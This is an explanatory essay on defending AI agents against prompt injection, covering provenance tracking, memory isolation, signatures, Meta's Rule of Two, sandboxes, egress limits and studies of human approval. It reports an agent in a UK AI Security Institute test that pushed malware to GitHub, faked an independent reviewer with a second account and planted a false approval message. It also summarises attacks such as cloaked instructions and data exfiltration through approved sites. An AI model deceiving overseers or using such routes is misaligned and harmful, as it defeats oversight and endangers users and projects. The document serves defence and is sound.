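*Agent-Sentry* (2026) looks for signs that text has passed through several sources. It records where each detail in a tool call came from and counts the consecutive untrusted retrievals that led to it. It treats two or more as a warning sign and assumes that any source it can't identify is hostile.

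An agent also needs to track who wrote what in its memory. If ElizaOS had stored the author with each record in its database, it could have refused to pay an address that came from a stranger's message.

When several users share an agent's memory, the software can label each entry or give each user a separate section. Separate sections are simpler, but they prevent users from benefiting from each other's notes. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews defences for teams of agents and suggests that dividing up memory and privileges may be more durable than filtering prompts alone.

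### Research systems and released products

CaMeL, FIDES and ARGUS are research systems whose published results come from benchmarks, not from use by customers. Microsoft has released a tutorial with code for FIDES. Developers can build a system like CaMeL into a product, but Willison objected in June 2025 that it doesn't help end users who combine tools themselves.

Some released software has a weaker form of labelling. OpenClaw marks contacts and locations as untrusted but relies on the model to act on the label. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare that combines similar labels with a record of each message's sender. The agent's software supplies this record, so the sender can't change it by choosing a new display name. The paper acknowledges that labelling outside text reduces the risk of injection but doesn't remove it. This fits Louck and colleagues' finding that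 models can repeat an author's name and still treat the claim as true.

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues concluded that current agents don't isolate trusted from untrusted data. They consider data-flow tracking one of the few defences that can stop data injection, but warn that good policies are hard to write for the wide range of data and actions in real work. Web pages are especially difficult because an agent often has to interpret a large, unstructured page as a whole.

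## What platforms and owners can restrict

Few released products can track where every piece of an agent's context came from. Platforms can still restrict what strangers write and how it reaches agents, and owners can restrict what an agent does after reading it, all without changing the model.

### Who may write where agents read

The simplest restriction is to keep strangers' text away from the agent. Lakera, for instance, advises accepting shared documents only from trusted domains. Meta suggests similar filters on the agent's side. For example, an email agent could read messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. A company's coding agent could check who wrote each source before reading it, and people could review texts that the filter wrongly rejected.

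Such filters also exclude honest strangers. If Cline had limited its agent to issues from known contributors, it would have blocked the attacker, but also the ordinary users whose bug reports the agent was meant to sort.

Filtering by sender also fails when a trusted person passes on a stranger's text, as the owner did with Imperva's contact. OpenClaw's documentation warns that the content itself is a threat, "not just the sender", even if only the owner can message the agent.

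### Shorter names and plainer characters

The contact names Imperva planted contained whole sentences, which would not fit in 30 characters. A length limit would cause few problems, though some people and places have longer names. Where a platform can't shorten names, the agent's software could cut them to the same length for the model and the owner, so that the owner at least sees what the model reads.

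A platform can also ban the brackets and quotation marks that help an outside author forge a record. Choi and colleagues found that removing such characters from all untrusted text made models worse at harmless tasks, because web addresses and file names need them. Banning them only in fields such as a sword's name should avoid this problem. But neither limit stops a short falsehood such as "Cheapest Sword in Town", which has only 22 characters, all letters and spaces.

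### Moderating posts aimed at agents

A platform can delete posts that try to instruct agents, or hide them from agents and leave them visible to people. Someone who comments on another company's platform normally can't vary the text by reader, so moderators can see what agents see and remove it for all of them at once. Attacks are harder to check for on the open web, where a site's owner can show different text to different visitors. Willison's *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (2026) describes a site built by Ayush Paul that displayed its planted text only to visitors identifying themselves as Anthropic's Claude, which made the attack harder for people to spot.

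Moderators usually act after a post appears, when some agents have already read it. Moderators also have to distinguish attacks from honest instructions, such as installation guides, and from warnings that quote an attack. A false restaurant recommendation contains nothing that would alert them. Rules against repetition are easy to get around, as Zenity Labs showed on Moltbook by using several accounts and varying its posts.

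The maker of an agent can also watch for attacks across all its users. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said in October 2025 that the company had prioritised systems for quickly blocking new attack campaigns. Willison (2025) welcomed this in the series of posts *Prompt injection*, but pointed out that such blocking comes too late for the first victims of a new attack.

### Account numbers and signatures

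If software identifies people by permanent account numbers, a stranger can't gain authority by copying someone's display name, as happened with Ash. This has almost no downside, because the platform can still show display names to human readers. But an account number doesn't show whether two accounts belong to different people.

An incident in July 2026 shows that a genuine account number does not make an endorsement trustworthy. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, with internet access and without their developers' usual safeguards. According to Willison, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to complete its exercise by getting malicious code into a real GitHub project. It opened two accounts, both with genuine account numbers, using one to propose the code and the other to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong.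 It also planted instructions for coding agents in an issue and left a fake bot message telling the next agent that the change had approval. The attempts failed, and another user publicly warned that the code was malware.

A digital signature is stronger evidence of authorship. The author keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the text and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the text and that nobody has changed the text since. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, requires signatures on code changes by both people and bots.

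Signatures could have exposed tampering in two earlier cases. If Moltbook's agents had signed their posts with keys kept on their own computers, any post that an outsider rewrote in the exposed database would have failed a signature check. If the rulebook Ash approved had been signed, the signature would have stopped matching after the outsider's first edit.

A signature proves whose key signed a text, but not that the text is true or safe to follow. The sword's seller could sign the misleading name, and Grok could have signed the transfer request that it posted for a stranger. Someone also has to issue the keys, replace them and cancel stolen ones. The agent's software has to check the signature, because an outside author can easily write "signature verified" in a comment.

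### Separate fields and the missing standard

When a platform sends data to agents, it can also separate the fields its server guarantees from those that users filled in. OpenClaw now makes this separation itself for contacts and locations. This takes little work, but it protects the owner only as far as the model follows the labels, unless software checks them before the agent acts.

Every developer has to design this separation alone because, as Imperva points out, no standard governs how a contact or location becomes model input.

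The US standards agency NIST has started work on agents, mostly on a different part of the problem. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (17 February 2026), NIST promises to support industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Its guidelines will be voluntary, according to *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

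A related paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a demonstration of how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The demonstration might include recording where prompts and data came from, so that software can use this information to decide what an agent may do. The first stage would cover agents inside organisations, but not external agents from untrusted sources. It would also exclude retrieval-augmented generation, the method that Slack AI used when PromptArmor attacked it.

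Most of the protocols under discussion identify an agent and limit its access. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* listed several, including OAuth 2.0, which lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposes cryptographically tying each action to what the user intended and recording which agent may carry out the task. Like Surapani and colleagues' delegation graph, it records who gave the agent authority, but not who wrote the comments the agent reads.

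In a reply to NIST in March, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, described agent identity infrastructure as "still maturing" and less detailed than agents and their users expect. NIST published the second post in its blog series on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. The post covers design principles. NIST also plans an online resource hub and formal publications.

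### Meta's Rule of Two

Owners and developers can use Meta's Rule of Two, published on 31 October 2025, to decide which of three abilities to remove from an unsupervised agent: (A) processing untrustworthy inputs, (B) accessing sensitive systems or private data, or (C) changing state or communicating externally. Meta intends the rule to apply until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

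Meta's example is an email agent that reads spam containing an instruction to forward the owner's private messages. The theft requires the agent to read untrusted email, access private messages, and send email. Removing any one of these abilities stops the theft but makes the agent less useful.

| Property removed | What the agent may do | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read email only from trusted senders | Help with messages from strangers |
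| B | Work only in a test environment with no private data | Help with the real inbox |
| C | Write only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Unsupervised replies to anyone else |

An agent can also change its combination of capabilities during a task. It might first browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

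The diagram in Meta's original post labelled every pair of properties "Safe", including A and C, the pair Willison objected to. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its owner's security, for example in a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "Lower risk".

Under Ayzenberg's reading, the rule also covers the agent in the sword market if its owner's money is worth protecting, because the agent then has all three properties and needs supervision. But this reading also makes the rule harder to follow. An agent usually enters a shared world to read what strangers write and to act there, so its owner can only supervise it or remove property B, perhaps by giving it an account with nothing valuable in it. Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available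 while no defence against prompt injection is reliable.

### Permissions, sandboxes and separate agents

People often give an agent their own password or a key that works for months. NIST recommends giving the agent a separate identity, with credentials that expire quickly and cover only the task. Logs then show whether the owner or the agent acted, and a stolen credential soon becomes useless. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has a logged-out mode in which the agent has no access to the owner's accounts. It is difficult to know what access a task will need, and Booth and colleagues list this among their open questions.

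Ordinary software has to enforce these limits. HiddenLayer, a security company, criticises OpenClaw for relying only on a suggestion in the system prompt to keep the model out of files outside its workspace. Lists of approved commands can also fail. Snowflake's Cortex agent could run certain commands without asking, but its software did not check whether an approved command contained another one. PromptArmor showed that text in a GitHub project could therefore make the agent run malware. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw. Willison therefore prefers to assume that an agent can do anything its process has permission to do.

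A sandbox, such as a container or a virtual machine, limits what an agent can access. Google says its Gemini Spark assistant runs every task in a fresh virtual machine and never exposes the user's credentials directly to the agent. A sandbox helps protect what is outside it, but the agent can still damage or leak the files it needs for its task. A sandbox also does little to stop online attacks if the agent has internet access, which the AI Security Institute deliberately allowed in its tests.

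Owners can also have one agent read strangers' text and another act. This helps only if the first can't influence the second by another route. Cline's issue-sorting agent had no access to the credentials for publishing releases, but it shared a store of temporary files with the nightly release process, which did, so an attack on the agent could reach the release process. A planted instruction can also pass from one agent to the next in a summary, as it did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' team of agents.

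Keeping a separate memory for each user would have prevented the ElizaOS transfer. It also limits how much a stranger's text can affect other users, but the agent can then no longer keep shared notes across users.

### Limits on outgoing connections

An agent that can contact only approved addresses has fewer ways to send data to an attacker. EchoLeak and SearchLeak got around such limits through Microsoft's own services. Willison describes three more cases from 2026:

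| Product | Limit | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI, an email assistant | Images could load only from approved sites, including Google Docs | A Google form on the same site stored data from the image's address |
| Claude Cowork, a general agent | Requests could go only to approved sites, including Anthropic's | The agent uploaded files to the attacker's own Anthropic account |
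| Claude's chat assistant | It could open only addresses that the user typed, a search returned, or a page it had opened linked to | The agent revealed personal details by its choice of links |

In the third case, Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the assistant from opening links it found in pages. Superhuman also fixed its flaw. In all three cases, the software applied its rule correctly, but the rule allowed a destination or a pattern of requests that an attacker could use.

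OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing requests more strictly. Willison approves of it because it relies on fixed rules that planted text can't change. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined data theft. Stuckey says the mode removes some functionality and suits people at higher risk. OpenAI warns that planted text can still make an answer less accurate, so an assistant in this mode could still recommend the wrong sword.

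### How well people review an agent's actions

When other limits would block too much, developers often have the agent ask its owner for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of such requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed practically anything.

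Most permission requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic also describes as developers, for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command didn't run, even if the tester approved it.

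Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve the command. Auto mode, in which a model instead of the owner checks each action, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The study measured whether people notice an obviously dangerous command, not whether they can detect prompt injection. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic paid for the study, used it to justify a new default, and doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. But the gap is large, and the decline over a session fits NIST's warning about "consent fatigue",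 in which people approve requests by reflex to keep work moving.

Anthropic commissioned a separate test of prompt injection from the company Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the models were already hard to deceive. When neither auto mode nor a person checked their actions, attempts succeeded an average of only 0.09% of the time, so the test is weak evidence that auto mode helps. Automatic review seemed to matter more for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, where it cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

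In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. It led Claude to run malicious code hidden among downloaded files. In a few runs, Claude noticed and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the command. The model never followed a planted instruction, so this was not prompt injection in the usual sense, but an owner would have suffered the same damage. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no access to keys or personal files.

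People may review plans better than single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though some rejections are probably about quality and not safety. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to ask for approval less often. Even a careful owner needs accurate information, and the coding agents that Choi and colleagues deceived didn't provide it. A payment request would be safer if ordinary software filled in the payee and the amount from the platform's records.

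### Who should bear the burden

Companies disagree about who is responsible for these restrictions. When PromptArmor first reported its attack, Slack replied that public messages were working as intended, which left whoever read them to deal with the problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) assigns much of the responsibility to the organisation that deploys the agent. It notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent may take, so the organisation's security team has to check whom the agent is acting for and limit it to permitted actions.

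A person at home has no security team. In 2025, Stuckey compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and said everyone needed to understand responsible usage. Willison replied that average users never really learned to avoid viruses, and that phones have done much better because they tightly restrict what software can do. He considers it unfair to expect almost any user to make security decisions. The approval figures from Claude Code support his view, since even people who write code rarely refuse a request.

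HiddenLayer, in criticizing OpenClaw, puts more responsibility on the agent's maker. OpenClaw's documentation describes firm limits, including sandboxes and restrictions on tools, but they protect only owners who use them. The Hacker News (2026) notes that a maker can't patch everything. OpenClaw's developers could fix the way it handled contacts, but addressing the weakness to phishing that Varonis found depends on limiting what the agent can do on its own.

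The platform is often the only party that knows which account wrote a text, and it can remove the text for every reader. But it doesn't know what an agent's owner asked for or what else the agent can access. It may not know that a visitor is an agent, especially if the agent logs in with its owner's password.

The agent's maker controls how text reaches the model, which tools are on by default and what an approval request looks like, so it is best placed to protect owners who never change a setting. But it needs the platform to identify reliably who wrote each piece of text, and only the owner can decide which accounts and files to put at risk. Anthropic took on part of the owner's work when it made auto mode the default, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.
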